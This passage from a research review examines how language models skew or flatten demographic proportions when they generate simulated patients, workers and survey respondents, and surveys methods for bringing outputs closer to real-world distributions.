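Gaps in knowledge don't explain the simulation errors either. GPT-4o's error in describing the answers to a question had almost no correlation with its error in simulating them (0.008). Even on the 25 questions it described worst, its descriptions had a smaller error than its simulations (0.34 compared with 0.49).

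For two open models, the researchers also compared the pooled answers of the simulated people with the distribution that the same model described. The distance was 0.51 for Qwen3-8B and 0.56 for Qwen2.5-7B. These gaps are inconsistencies within each model, whatever the public really thinks, because a model's simulated people should add up to roughly the public it describes.

GPT-4o also gave the same answer in all 50 calls for 57 of 100 combinations of a person and a question. This is weaker evidence of a failure, because a real person might also answer consistently. But real people who share six characteristics often disagree, so random draws from everyone who fits a description should vary.

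The advantage of describing may be smaller for a choice between two options, such as male or female. On eight survey questions with two answers, it shrank to between 0.02 and 0.06 for three open models, though eight questions are too few to measure the difference precisely.

### Models that reverse the pattern

Newer models mostly show the same gap, with one clear exception. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and stated distributions on nine tasks involving economic games, personality surveys and age. It used Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move along a scale to turn one distribution into another. The table covers people's first moves in games, on a scale of 0 to 100, and their answers to personality questions, on a scale of 1 to 5.

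| Model | Games, simulated | Games, stated | Survey answers, simulated | Survey answers, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.3 | 0.43 | 0.78 |

Centaur, a model trained on records of people's behaviour in psychology experiments, simulated people more accurately than it described them on all nine tasks. Training on many people's differing choices can evidently teach a model to produce a realistic spread of behaviour that it can't state as percentages. But Centaur may just be bad at answering factual questions. It got 38% of the benchmark's multiple-choice economics problems right, compared with about 95% for the best general models.

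Huang and colleagues conclude that models trained on behavioural data tend to reverse the usual pattern and are more accurate when sampling from a distribution than when stating it, but their figures clearly support this only for Centaur. The three other behaviourally trained models they tested both ways were more accurate when stating the distribution on six, four and four of the nine tasks. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, had similarly mixed results and was more accurate when stating it on five of the nine.

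The two methods also give a model different information, because some simulation prompts included the person's other answers, while questions about the whole population did not. Claude Opus 5 did slightly better in simulation on the survey task that supplied these answers, so the size of the gap depends partly on the task.

As with the estimates of voters' race, accuracy about individuals conflicted with accuracy about the population. Claude Opus 5 ranked first of 20 models at predicting individuals, but the standard deviation of its predictions was only 53% as large as that of people's real responses. Centaur reached 93% but ranked 18th at predicting individuals.

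### What models state about diseases

Survey results don't guarantee that models know the demographics of diseases. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) questioned Llama 3.1 8B about diabetes. Some answers gave Black, Hispanic and Asian people a higher risk than White people, in line with US data. Others gave White people the highest prevalence and attributed this to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The answers also conflicted on whether men or women were at lower risk.

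The researchers always took the model's most likely next word, so random sampling can't have caused the contradictions. A small model may therefore have no stable figure to sample from. Larger models may do better, but to show that they know a prevalence, they would have to give a correct answer that stays about the same when the question is reworded.

Andrew and Montalbano's self-prompting experiment came close to testing both whether a model knows a prevalence and whether it samples from it. When asked, GPT-3.5 gave information about other ethnic groups that its first cases of inherited diseases had not reflected. But this answer became part of the next prompt, so the experiment didn't measure stated prevalence separately from ordinary case-writing.

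### Predictions of four hypotheses

At least four hypotheses could explain which patients appear in a model's cases. The model may have learned the real prevalence and sample in proportion to it, or it may have learned the prevalence but overrepresent the most common groups. It may also reproduce the proportions in its training text, or produce the patient who seems most typical of the disease. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts.

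| Test | Known and sampled fairly | Known but sharpened | Text proportions learned | Typical case chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | Real share | Real share | Share in the text, unless the text states the real figure | No clear prediction |
| Separate calls | Real share | Larger majority for the same group | Share in the text | One group nearly every time |
| Many cases in one call | Real share | Closer to the real share if the model balances the set | Share in the text | More variety if the model treats the set as representative |
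| Token probabilities | Real share | Real share if temperature causes the sharpening, exaggerated if training does | Share in the text | Nearly all on one group |
| Different country | Matches that country's patients | Exaggerates that country's majority | Matches text about that country | Little change unless the typical patient changes |
| Equal or reversed sex ratio | Matches the real ratio | Equal stays equal, and any majority grows | Depends on the text | No lean if neither sex is typical |

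The next table compares these predictions with existing results. "Open" marks a test for which the experiments described so far provide no direct result.

| Test | Results for patients | Results for other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | Open, though Llama 3.1 8B contradicted itself about diabetes | More accurate than simulated survey answers in most general models |
| Separate calls | GPT-4 made 97% of arthritis patients women (real share 66%) | GPT-4o gave one answer in at least 98% of calls |
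| Many cases in one call | Open | GPT-4o's lists of 20 came within 0.05 of the given proportions |
| Token probabilities | Open, though GPT-4's arthritis cases imply about 93% women | GPT-4o gave 99.7% to an option with a chance of about 50% |
| Different country | GPT-4 wrote more White patients for Canada and Norway, but sarcoidosis patients remained disproportionately Black | Open |
| Equal or reversed sex ratio | GPT-4 wrote too many men with COVID-19, and Ernie made 79% of hypertension patients men (real share 42%) | Four models made most chefs women (real share 23%) |

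The results of the separate calls rule out fair sampling. Exaggerating the real sex ratio can't be the only cause of the skew, because that would not produce the male majority in Ernie's hypertension cases.

The marble experiment makes very high exponents, like the one above 40 for one of Docking and colleagues' diseases, less implausible, because it shows that a model can treat even a tiny majority as decisive. But it doesn't show that sharpening is the most likely explanation, because the marble prompts included exact counts and the requests for patients did not.

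Text proportions don't explain all the results either, and neither does the choice of a typical case. The extra men with COVID-19, for example, could come from a default preference for "man" when the disease suggests neither sex, much as GPT-4o mini preferred purple marbles to white ones. No experiment described so far tests this directly. The results therefore fit a mixture of causes better than any one of the four hypotheses.

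Researchers could use existing methods to get the missing results on token probabilities. Ahsan and colleagues already used OLMo's probability of writing "Male" to measure how far their changes to its activations altered a patient's gender. In about 60% of its cases, OLMo wrote the word "gender" followed by "male" or "female", so the relevant token is easy to find. Comparing that token's probability before any intervention with both the real share and the share that OLMo states would help to show where the exaggeration arises.

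### Separating wrong knowledge from poor sampling

If a model stated the share of women among arthritis patients and also wrote arthritis cases in separate conversations, its total excess in log-odds would divide into two parts:

total excess = [logit(stated share) − logit(real share)] + [logit(share in cases) − logit(stated share)]

The first bracket measures the error in the prevalence the model gives, and the second measures how much its generated text exaggerates that prevalence. GPT-4's total excess for arthritis was 2.98. The table shows how this excess would divide between the two brackets for three invented answers from a model with the same output.

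| Stated share of women | Error in knowledge | Exaggeration in the cases |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.00 | 2.98 |
| 79% | 0.66 | 2.32 |
| 90% | 1.53 | 1.44 |

An answer of 66% would show that the model had learned the prevalence despite its lopsided cases. An answer of 90% would mean that about half of the excess came from a mistaken estimate of the prevalence. Asking about many diseases in this way would test the claim by Tsintsiper and colleagues much more directly than counting "male" and "female" labels.

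An accurate answer about prevalence wouldn't prove that the model used that information when it wrote the cases. The model might repeat a percentage from a textbook but choose patients through a separate association between the disease and women, like the one Ahsan and colleagues found in OLMo.

Using an invented disease would remove that association. The prompt could say that 70% of patients are women and ask for one case per call, and a second run could change the figure to 70% men. A model that always chooses the more common sex would switch from women to men, as GPT-4o switched from A to B. A further test could falsely state that 70% of rheumatoid arthritis patients are men, to show whether the stated figure or the learned association has more influence.

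## When outputs are flatter than reality or skewed the other way

Language models sometimes shrink or reverse real differences between groups instead of exaggerating them, and a single set of outputs can contain all three errors. A correction that assumes exaggeration everywhere would make some of these errors worse.

### Invented workers in 41 occupations

All three errors appear in van der Linden and colleagues' audit, which compared invented workers written by GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium with 2023 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Each model wrote 10,000 profiles per occupation, except DeepSeek, which wrote 1,000. That makes about 1.27 million profiles, fewer than the 1.5 million the paper reports. The researchers sent every request separately.

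For gender, all four models' results follow the S-shaped curve typical of exaggeration. The models wrote too many men into male-dominated jobs such as truck driver, and too many women into female-dominated jobs such as nurse.

The researchers separated this exaggeration from a uniform shift by fitting a curve to each model's results. For an occupation with a typical share of women (about 36%), the shift in women's share was +10.7 percentage points for GPT-4, +9.1 for DeepSeek, +6.9 for Mistral and −7.6 for Gemini. Gemini's negative figure is odd because it made 85% of software developers women (20% in reality) and 78% of engineers (15%). The fitting method gives less weight to outliers like these. Without that weighting, Gemini's shift is about +1 point, so its apparent tilt towards men depends on the method.

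For race, the average errors were −31 points for White workers, −9 for Black workers, +17 for Hispanic workers and +12 for Asian workers. Some of the White shortfall arises because the official figures count a worker who is both White and Hispanic in both groups, while fewer than 1% of the models' workers had more than one label. For cooks, the overlap in the official figures is about 33 points, so a model that matched the workforce perfectly but gave each person one label would still seem to write too few White or Hispanic cooks.

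The researchers treat Black workers as an exception to exaggeration because the differences between occupations shrank in the outputs. On their fitted curve, an occupation with 11% Black workers comes out at 0.3% and one with 20% at 1.9%, so a real difference of 9 points becomes less than 2.

In log-odds, however, the models exaggerate the difference between those two occupations. The real odds double from one to the other, while the models' odds rise more than sixfold. Sharpening with an exponent of about 2.8 would turn 11% into 0.3% and 20% into 2.0%, almost exactly the fitted values. Sharpening can therefore shrink a small group to almost nothing in every occupation, which makes the differences between occupations look smaller in percentage points. It can't explain the other racial results, because it would also have enlarged the White majority in most occupations.

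Gemini's results for race show that realistic variety does not guarantee realistic proportions. Its average entropy for race, a measure of variety, was 1.26, close to the real-world figure of 1.32. Yet it underrepresented White workers more than the other three models did, and it made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic.

The same profiles flattened the pay gap between men and women. In the 25 occupations with official figures for both sexes, men typically earned $7,592 a year more than women. In the profiles from three of the four models, the typical gap was zero. These models seem to have based salaries on occupation and not on gender, even though they had exaggerated the link between occupation and gender.

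### More women in the same order

A shift and a stereotype can also coexist. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models from the Llama, Gemma, GPT-4o and Gemini families to write the opening of a story about a worker. They collected 75 openings per model for each of 106 occupations and inferred the main character's gender from the name, which was correct for about 99% of a hand-checked sample.

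The share of men among the characters was lower than in the US workforce for all ten models, by an average of 14 to 29 percentage points. Across the ten models, women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did so in only five.

The order of the occupations still followed stereotypes. The researchers ranked the occupations by their share of men in the stories and compared this ranking with one based on official labour figures and another based on a 2003 study in which people rated how male or female each job seemed. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which the Cross-Care study also used. A tau of 0.70 means that about 85% of pairs of occupations appear in the same order in both rankings. Tau was between 0.46 and 0.74 for the human ratings and between 0.34 and 0.66 for the labour figures. For every model, the ranking from the stories agreed more closely with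 the human ratings than with the labour figures.

These figures may overstate the preference for stereotypes over statistics. The official data combines some jobs, such as writers and authors, that the human ratings keep separate. These coarser categories would lower agreement with the labour figures even if the models had learned the real proportions. For GPT-4o, the difference was small anyway, at 0.57 against 0.54.

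The study shows that the models' outputs shifted heavily towards women and ranked jobs in a stereotyped order. It doesn't show how much the models exaggerated the differences between jobs, because rankings don't measure the size of a difference.

Chen, Zhan and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the shift, because GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model without it, wrote men in 82% of its stories. But GPT-2 XL also differs from the newer models in size and training text, and the base version of OLMo 3 wrote too many women even before post-training.

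### How much a person's group explains

Survey simulations reverse the task, so the prompt states who the person is and the model supplies an opinion. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave two Claude models and two Llama models the demographic details of real survey respondents. The models answered 10 questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries.

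For each question, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in answers a person's group explains. This share, called eta-squared, is 0% if knowing the group doesn't help predict the answer and 100% if the group fully determines it. Among real Americans, political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles. In the models' answers, they explained 60–69%. For confidence in banks, the real figure is about 1.5%, and the highest model figure was about 67%.

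These are the most dramatic cases. Across all the US questions and groupings, a model's share typically exceeded the real one by only 3 to 10 percentage points, and some of that may be chance. Each question had about 100 simulated respondents. Even if their answers had nothing to do with politics, sorting them into seven political groups would "explain" about 6% of the variation by chance. The real figures come from thousands of respondents, so chance adds almost nothing to them.

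The models also widened the gaps between groups. The researchers measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest share of people at the upper end of the answer scale. Depending on the model, the typical gap was 1.3 to 4.1 times the real one in the US survey and 2.0 to 4.7 times in the international one. Small samples inflate this measure too, but not enough to explain the largest errors. Real education groups differ by less than 5 points on whether government or individuals should provide for people, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 put them 74 points apart.

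Sonnet also picked the wrong group as the most extreme in 50% of the US comparisons and 72% of the international ones. If it had only exaggerated real differences, the most extreme group would have stayed the same. Some of these mistakes matter little because the groups' real values were nearly tied.

### Simulated patients whose racial gaps disappear

A larger experiment on mental health seems to contradict the survey results. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Patrick Keough had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and GLM-4.7 fill in questionnaires as psychiatric patients. The patients covered 120 combinations of race, gender identity, income and relationship status. Each model answered 30 times per combination in each of two formats, for a total of 28,800 responses. He told the models to base their answers on the statistical likelihood of symptoms for each combination.

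One questionnaire, the PHQ-8, scores depression from 0 to 24. Keough compared the simulated patients' scores with those from a national US health survey. The table shows the differences between groups. It includes only cisgender simulated patients because the survey doesn't identify transgender people.

| Difference in average score | Real adults | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Black minus White | +0.33 | −0.13 |
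| Hispanic minus White | +0.24 | −0.03 |
| Asian minus White | −0.76 | −1.07 |
| Low income minus high income | +2.02 | +4.75 |

The first two simulated gaps are statistically indistinguishable from zero. For Black and White patients, though, the average combines opposite results from different models. DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini reproduced about two-thirds of the real gap (+0.21 and +0.22), while Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7 reversed it (−0.39 and −0.56).

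The models kept the direction of the Asian–White gap, and the apparent exaggeration could be due to chance. They clearly exaggerated the income gap, but by less than it appears in the table. The simulated low-income patients were also on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, and real adults on Medicaid have higher depression scores than others with similar incomes. If the real low-income group includes only adults on Medicaid, the real gap rises to about 3.3 points, and the simulated gap is about 1.4 times as large.

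The simulated illness was too severe in every group, with average scores 2.8 to 5.5 points too high. Moderate depression was also too common, with 18% of simulated patients reaching the threshold, compared with 7.5% of real adults. The setting may explain part of the excess, because people who see a doctor have higher scores than the general public, but about half of it remains when the comparison is with primary-care patients.

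None of the 14,400 simulated cisgender patients had severe depression (a score of 20 or more). A random sample of that many adults would include about 86 severe cases. Keough warns against comparing the models' overall variance with the population's, because each combination had one fixed description rather than many different individuals. The lack of severe cases still matters to anyone using such records for training or testing.

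### Variation between groups and within them

The survey and mental-health results are compatible because they measure different things. The survey benchmark's main measure is a share of variation, while Keough compared group averages. The law of total variance connects the two:

total variance = variance of the group averages + average variance within groups

Eta-squared is the first term on the right divided by the total. If the group averages have a variance of 0.1 and people within each group have a variance of 0.9, group membership explains 0.1 out of 1.0, or 10%. Now suppose a model gets every group average right but gives nearly the same answer for everyone in a group, so the variance within groups falls to 0.1. Group membership then explains 0.1 out of 0.2, or 50%.

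The group averages can change too. Doubling every gap multiplies the variance between groups by four, and halving every gap divides it by four.

| Model's answers | Variance between groups | Variance within groups | Share explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match reality | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Less variety within groups | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Gaps doubled | 0.4 | 0.9 | 31% |
| Gaps doubled, less variety | 0.4 | 0.1 | 80% |
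| Gaps halved, less variety | 0.025 | 0.1 | 20% |
| Gaps reversed, less variety | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Gaps removed, less variety | 0 | 0.1 | 0% |

When gaps between groups halve and variety within them falls, group membership explains twice as large a share of the variation as in reality. Two researchers could therefore look at the same outputs and both be right, one reporting that the model stereotypes people and the other that it understates group differences. Eta-squared, which measures that share, also has no sign, so it is the same whether a gap is preserved or reversed.

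If loss of variety were the only cause, the variance within groups would have to fall by 93–95% to produce the 60–69% figure for attitudes to gender roles. If the gaps between groups also doubled, a fall of 70–80% would be enough. The benchmark found larger gaps as well, so both changes probably contributed.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, provide figures that separate the two changes. They built 14,000 simulated respondents from real people in 28 European countries, using details such as country and personal values, and compared the simulated and real answers to 15 questions about attitudes. The table sets the variance of the real answers at 1. The paper reports the first and last columns, and the other two can be calculated from them.

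| | Explained by the person's details | Not explained | Total variance | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 70% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 73% |

If the models had lost only individual variation, the shares explained would have been about 41% for Gemini and 53% for GPT-5-mini. Larger differences between types of people account for the rest. GPT-5-mini has a higher share explained than Gemini but smaller differences between types.

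When there are only two options, such as the sex of a patient or worker, distributional collapse always distorts the proportions. If 66% of patients with a disease are women, the variance is 0.66 × 0.34, or about 0.22, and it can fall only if the share of women rises above 66% or drops below 34%. In a survey with a scale from 1 to 5, collapse can leave the average intact, because everyone can answer 3 without changing an average of 3.

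### What makes a real gap disappear

Less variety within groups can't explain the missing racial gaps in depression scores. By itself it would leave those gaps unchanged and make them easier to detect. For a gap to disappear, the model's errors have to differ between the groups:

simulated gap = real gap + (average error for group A − average error for group B)

In Keough's data, the average score was 3.77 points too high for Black patients and 4.24 too high for White patients. The difference between these errors, −0.47, more than cancels the real gap of +0.33. If both averages had been 4 points too high, the severity would have been badly wrong but the gap would have been correct. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that even small errors in statistical estimates will bias a comparison between groups if the errors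 depend on group membership, even when they average out to zero.

A model can make errors that exactly cancel a gap by ignoring the group. If it gives Black and White patients the same score, its errors for the two groups will differ by the size of the real gap. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, found evidence that models ignore race when a description also contains other traits. They asked eight models how 1,000 Americans with one, two or three stated traits would answer survey questions, and compared the results with real respondents.

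When race was the only trait, GPT-4o mini's answers differed from the national average by about as much as real people's did, with a total variation distance of 0.080 for both. The model exaggerated the effects of gender (0.074 against a real 0.039) and party (0.130 against 0.071). With two traits, the shift in real groups' opinions was close to the sum of the two separate effects, but the models' answers mostly reflected only one trait.

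The researchers inferred this from the models' errors. In 75–82% of comparisons, the error for a person with two traits looked more like the error for one of those traits than like the sum of both errors. The test somewhat favours the single trait, so even a model that combined traits perfectly would have scored about 40%. A model that always dropped a trait would have scored about 84%, so the models were close to dropping one every time.

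The models underweighted race more than any other trait, relative to its real importance. The pattern was just as strong in the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B as in their tuned versions, so post-training did not create it in those two models.

Keough's simulated patients had four traits each, so income and gender identity may have reduced the effect of race. This would fit the large income gap and the small racial ones, but it doesn't explain why the Asian–White gap remained. Models may also simulate opinions differently from symptoms.

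Adding detail to a prompt can also make the same model switch from exaggerating differences to flattening them. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, had four open models answer survey questions as people from different countries. When the prompt gave only the country, the differences between countries scored 184% to 501% on a scale where 100% matches reality. When it also gave a detailed personality and biography, they scored 14% to 59%. The scale grows roughly with the square of the differences, so the differences were about 1.4 to 2.2 times their real size with the short prompt and 0.4 to 0.8 times with the long one.

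Part of that flattening came from the study's design. The researchers drew the biographical details from the same list for every country, so the simulated Kenyans and Germans had more similar mixes of beliefs and personalities than real Kenyans and Germans do.

### When everyone gives the same answer

Severe collapse can shrink differences between groups even when the model takes every trait into account. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that simulated samples kept only 23–24% of the real standard deviation in opinions, which is about 5–6% of the variance. If a trait explains 10% of the variance in real opinions, the simulated gaps between its groups must be smaller than the real ones, because the variance between groups can't exceed the total variance.

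Collapse within each group can either widen or erase the gap between groups. According to *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), GPT-4 and Llama 405B were nearly unanimous about abortion in 80% of the demographic subgroups tested, with more than 95% of answers the same. When a model makes two groups with slight majorities unanimous, a gap of a few points between them grows to 100 if the majorities are on opposite sides and disappears if they are on the same side.

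Unlike studies that find too little variety, Rennard and Xypolopoulos report that their models' answers were more spread out than those of real people. How they asked probably explains much of the disagreement. Their main experiment asked for all 1,000 people's answers at once, and models generally give more varied results when they describe a whole distribution than when they answer for one person at a time.

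### When to expect each pattern

Models are most likely to exaggerate when the prompt gives them one strong clue and the groups have different typical answers. Examples of such clues are a country name with no other details, or an occupation when the model has to choose a gender. In these cases, the model often gets the direction of the difference right. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found that simulated respondents' answers varied too little but correctly predicted which questions would divide groups, and in which direction, for three of the four kinds of group tested.

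Flattening is more likely when the groups share a typical answer or when another detail influences the output more. The missing pay gap fits this, because an occupation suggests a typical salary and the worker's gender adds little. Small real differences are especially easy to lose, since a slight difference in the model's errors between groups can cancel them.

A model reverses a real difference only if its error runs in the opposite direction and is larger than that difference. If the model also exaggerates, a uniform shift has to be larger still. Women are 23% of US chefs, a log-odds of −1.21. With a slope of 1, any shift above 1.21 would make most chefs women, but with a slope of 2 the shift would have to exceed 2.42. A shift that large would also make women the majority in most other male-dominated jobs, but GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral did not do that. Something specific to that occupation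 must therefore explain the female chefs, and the audit doesn't identify it.

The results for Black people are even harder to explain. GPT-4 typically overstated their share of patients by 15 percentage points, yet understated their share of workers by about 11 points in a typical occupation. A general tendency to overstate or understate their share can't produce both errors. Medical writers may mention race mostly when a patient is Black, which would affect the results for diseases but not jobs. However, nobody has made the equivalent count of mentions of race in text about occupations. It would also help to test one model, using one prompt format, on diseases and occupations with the same real shares of Black people.

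## Ways to bring outputs closer to real proportions

Models err in different directions, so no single correction, such as generating more men or more minority patients, would fix every error. Any correction also needs a target, and Hansen and colleagues argue that there is no clear "ideal distribution" of demographic groups in training text because the right one depends on what the model is for. The right distribution for generated patient cases likewise depends on their purpose.

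Real prevalence is the natural target for a simulated population. Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic tool that misses arthritis in 2% of women and 10% of men who have it. If 66% of the test cases are women, as among real patients, the tool misses 4.7% of cases. If 97% are women, as in GPT-4's cases, it misses 2.2%, and the hospital would underestimate the real miss rate by about half.

Hansen and colleagues warn that matching the population could erase small groups, such as Pacific Islanders, from a model's outputs. By their figures, Pacific Islanders are 0.19% of the US population, so a random sample of 200 people would include none about 68% of the time. A teacher who wants students to recognise a disease in anyone may therefore prefer to show the same number of cases from each group. Students could then conclude that the disease is equally common in every group, so the teacher would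 have to give the actual rates separately.

With weights, one set of cases can serve both purposes. A set of 100 women and 100 men with arthritis gives plenty of practice with each. If each woman's case counts as 1.32 cases and each man's as 0.68, averages over the set also match a population that is 66% women. If the patient's sex doesn't matter to the task, the prompt can let the model leave it out, much as some models abstained when they had the option.

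### Drawing the patient outside the model

The most direct remedy takes the choice of patient away from the model. An ordinary random-number generator picks the demographics, and the model only writes the case. For a set of arthritis cases, the procedure could be:

1. Define the population, such as US adults living with rheumatoid arthritis, and find figures for it.
2. Build a table with one row for each combination of age band, sex and race, and enter that combination's share of patients.
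3. For each case, draw a row at random according to the shares.
4. Give the row to the model as fixed facts and ask for one case.
5. Check that the finished text matches the row. If it doesn't, ask again with the same row.
6. Count the groups in the finished set and compare them with the table.

In step 5, drawing a new row after a failure would over-represent patients whom the model describes reliably. Random draws also vary by chance. A set of 200 cases would average 132 women, with a standard deviation of about 7. Multiplying each group's share by 200 and rounding instead gives almost exactly the right number every time.

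The table needs to list combinations of age, sex and race because the three are related. In an invented example, half of the patients are under 50. Women are 80% of the younger patients and 52% of the older ones, so they are 66% of all patients. The table for this example shows what 200 cases would look like if a program drew age and sex together or separately.

| | Women under 50 | Men under 50 | Women 50 and over | Men 50 and over |
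|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn together | 80 | 20 | 52 | 48 |
| Drawn separately | 66 | 34 | 66 | 34 |

Both sets have 132 women and 100 patients under 50, so checking one attribute at a time would reveal no problem. But the total variation distance between them is 0.14, which means about one case in seven would have to change for the sets to match.

Published statistics often give only one attribute at a time, so they don't show which attributes occur together. Drawing whole records of real people avoids this problem because each record already contains a realistic combination. Jang and colleagues did this for their survey simulations, but it did not make the simulated answers more accurate.

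### Cases built from German triage records

*Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* describes a 2026 project in Germany that took much more than demographics from real data. The researchers drew a random sample of 50,000 assessments from 3.2 million recorded by the country's medical on-call service. A program grouped similar assessments into clusters. The researchers kept the 498 clusters with at least 30 assessments, then added 16 smaller ones that contained only emergencies, so that rare but dangerous cases would not be lost. These 514 clusters covered 96.8% of the sample.

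For each cluster, an algorithm produced one representative assessment, close to the cluster's centre and with as many answered questions as possible. Its weight was the number of assessments in the cluster. GPT-4.1 then turned the questions and answers into prose, under instructions to use only the information provided.

The model performed its role well. In 50 cases containing 761 question-and-answer pairs, the researchers found one invented statement and four misrepresentations. They also found 24 omissions, but 21 of them concerned a single question about whether the patient's life was in immediate danger.

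The demographics were less accurate, and the error arose before GPT-4.1 wrote anything. Women made up 57.4% of the sample but 70.9% of the weighted representatives, the same change that sharpening with an exponent of 3 would produce. The share of children aged 9 to 13 fell from 2.2% to 0.2%.

The exaggeration came from choosing one typical case per cluster. Many symptoms occur in both sexes, so women, the majority overall, were also the majority in most clusters. About 84% of the women's assessments were in clusters with a female majority, but only 38% of the men's were in clusters with a male majority. If every typical case had been of its cluster's majority sex, women would have been up to 75% of the weighted cases. A set of cases can therefore exaggerate a majority even when it comes from real records, is weighted correctly and involves no stereotype.

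The researchers point out that if the weights were changed to correct the sex ratio, they would no longer reflect how common each pattern of symptoms is. Picking a random assessment from each cluster would preserve the sex ratio on average, but some of those patients would be unusual for their cluster, and their records would be less complete.

### Asking for several cases at once

When no suitable table exists, the model itself may be able to supply the proportions. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the prompt asks for five responses, each with its probability, instead of one response. They argue that post-training makes a model give the most typical answer to any request, but when the request is for a distribution, the most typical answer is roughly the distribution the model learned in pretraining.

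Researchers tested verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers with their probabilities, on the names of US states. When asked for one state at a time, models kept answering California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed states with probabilities, the averages over ten trials were close to how often each state appeared in the RedPajama corpus (a KL divergence of 0.12). In creative writing, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied in meaning, and larger models gained more than smaller ones. After preference training, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model kept about 67% of its base model's variety with verbalized sampling, compared with 24% when asked for one poem at a time.

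For patient cases, the method's main weakness is that it is meant to match the proportions in the training text. Even if it worked perfectly, it would reproduce any over-representation of Black patients the model had learned from that text. Another weakness is that most of the tests measured variety, which can rise while the proportions get worse.

How the user applies the probabilities also matters. According to Zhang and colleagues' analysis, asking for a plain list tends to produce an even spread of items. An even spread of arthritis patients would be half men, compared with 34% in reality. Keeping all five cases but ignoring their probabilities could cause the same error. To use the probabilities, a program has to either draw one case according to them or weight all five by them.

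Other researchers report weaker results for verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the original verbalized sampling prompt with a plain request for all possible answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 78% of the possibilities with the original prompt and 93% with the plain request. Small models may also give inaccurate probabilities. In a test of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probabilities it listed were typically at a total variation distance of 0.71 from the target.

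When no published table gives the percentages, it is safer to ask the model for them once, compare its answer with any related published figures, and then randomly sample the patients outside the model.

For uses that need a separate call for each person, Jang and colleagues propose varying the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the personal details in the prompt. In their survey simulations, this reduced GPT-4o's average distance from real answers from 0.46 to 0.36, and the gaps between Democrats and Republicans followed the real gaps more closely. Changing only spaces and punctuation had almost no effect. Varied phrasing is unlikely to be enough for patient cases, because GPT-4's arthritis cases were lopsided even across ten prompt formats.

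### Training a model to sample

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, tried to correct the model's probabilities directly. They used reinforcement learning in which a model answers the same prompt 64 times and answers with above-average rewards become more likely. Scoring the whole group on how well it matches the target doesn't work, because all 64 answers get the same score and none is above average. They therefore gave each answer its own reward:

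reward = 2 × (target share of this answer − its share among the other 63 answers)

Suppose the target is 66% women and a group contains 60 women and 4 men. For each woman, 59 of the other 63 answers are also women (94%), so the reward is 2 × (0.66 − 0.94), or about −0.55. For each man, only 3 of the other 63 are men (5%), so the reward is 2 × (0.34 − 0.05), or about +0.58. Training then makes "man" more likely. Both rewards approach zero as the proportions approach the target.

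The researchers trained the small Qwen model on targets such as biased coins and tested it on five families of distributions absent from its training. The table compares methods by their typical distance from the target, minus the distance a perfect sampler would show by chance. It also gives scores on two general tests.

| Method | Distance beyond chance | Knowledge test | Following instructions |
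|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Verbalized sampling | 0.518 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the stated probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Reward for each answer | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The new reward worked best and did little damage to other abilities, but it removed only 36% of the excess distance. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model on coloured balls in an urn and on survey answers from different countries, and the results were better. On an unseen task about the book preferences of demographic groups, training removed 61–72% of the excess, and 56–69% when the prompt left out the probabilities and the model had to infer them from the context. This last test is the closest to a request for an arthritis patient. The knowledge score fell by 2.1 points in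 this experiment.

Arabi and colleagues studied only tasks with a fixed list of possible answers and left free text for future work. In principle, a program could read the patient's sex from each finished case and apply the same reward. This would require accurate base rates for every disease in the training set and a model that sometimes describes patients of the less common sex. If all 64 cases in a group describe women, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing. A model that gives "woman" a probability of 99.9% would produce such a group 94% of the time.

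Ordinary fine-tuning on real data is an alternative. Skobelev and colleagues used it to bring the variety of survey answers close to human levels. It would need thousands of representative real cases, and published case reports are not representative.

### Keeping variety in preference training

Developers can also change preference training so that it narrows outputs less. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed which responses the model learns from. For each prompt, the model generates a pool of responses and a reward model scores them. Standard training contrasts the highest-scoring response with the lowest. The new method contrasts the most unusual of the high-scoring responses with the most common of the low-scoring ones.

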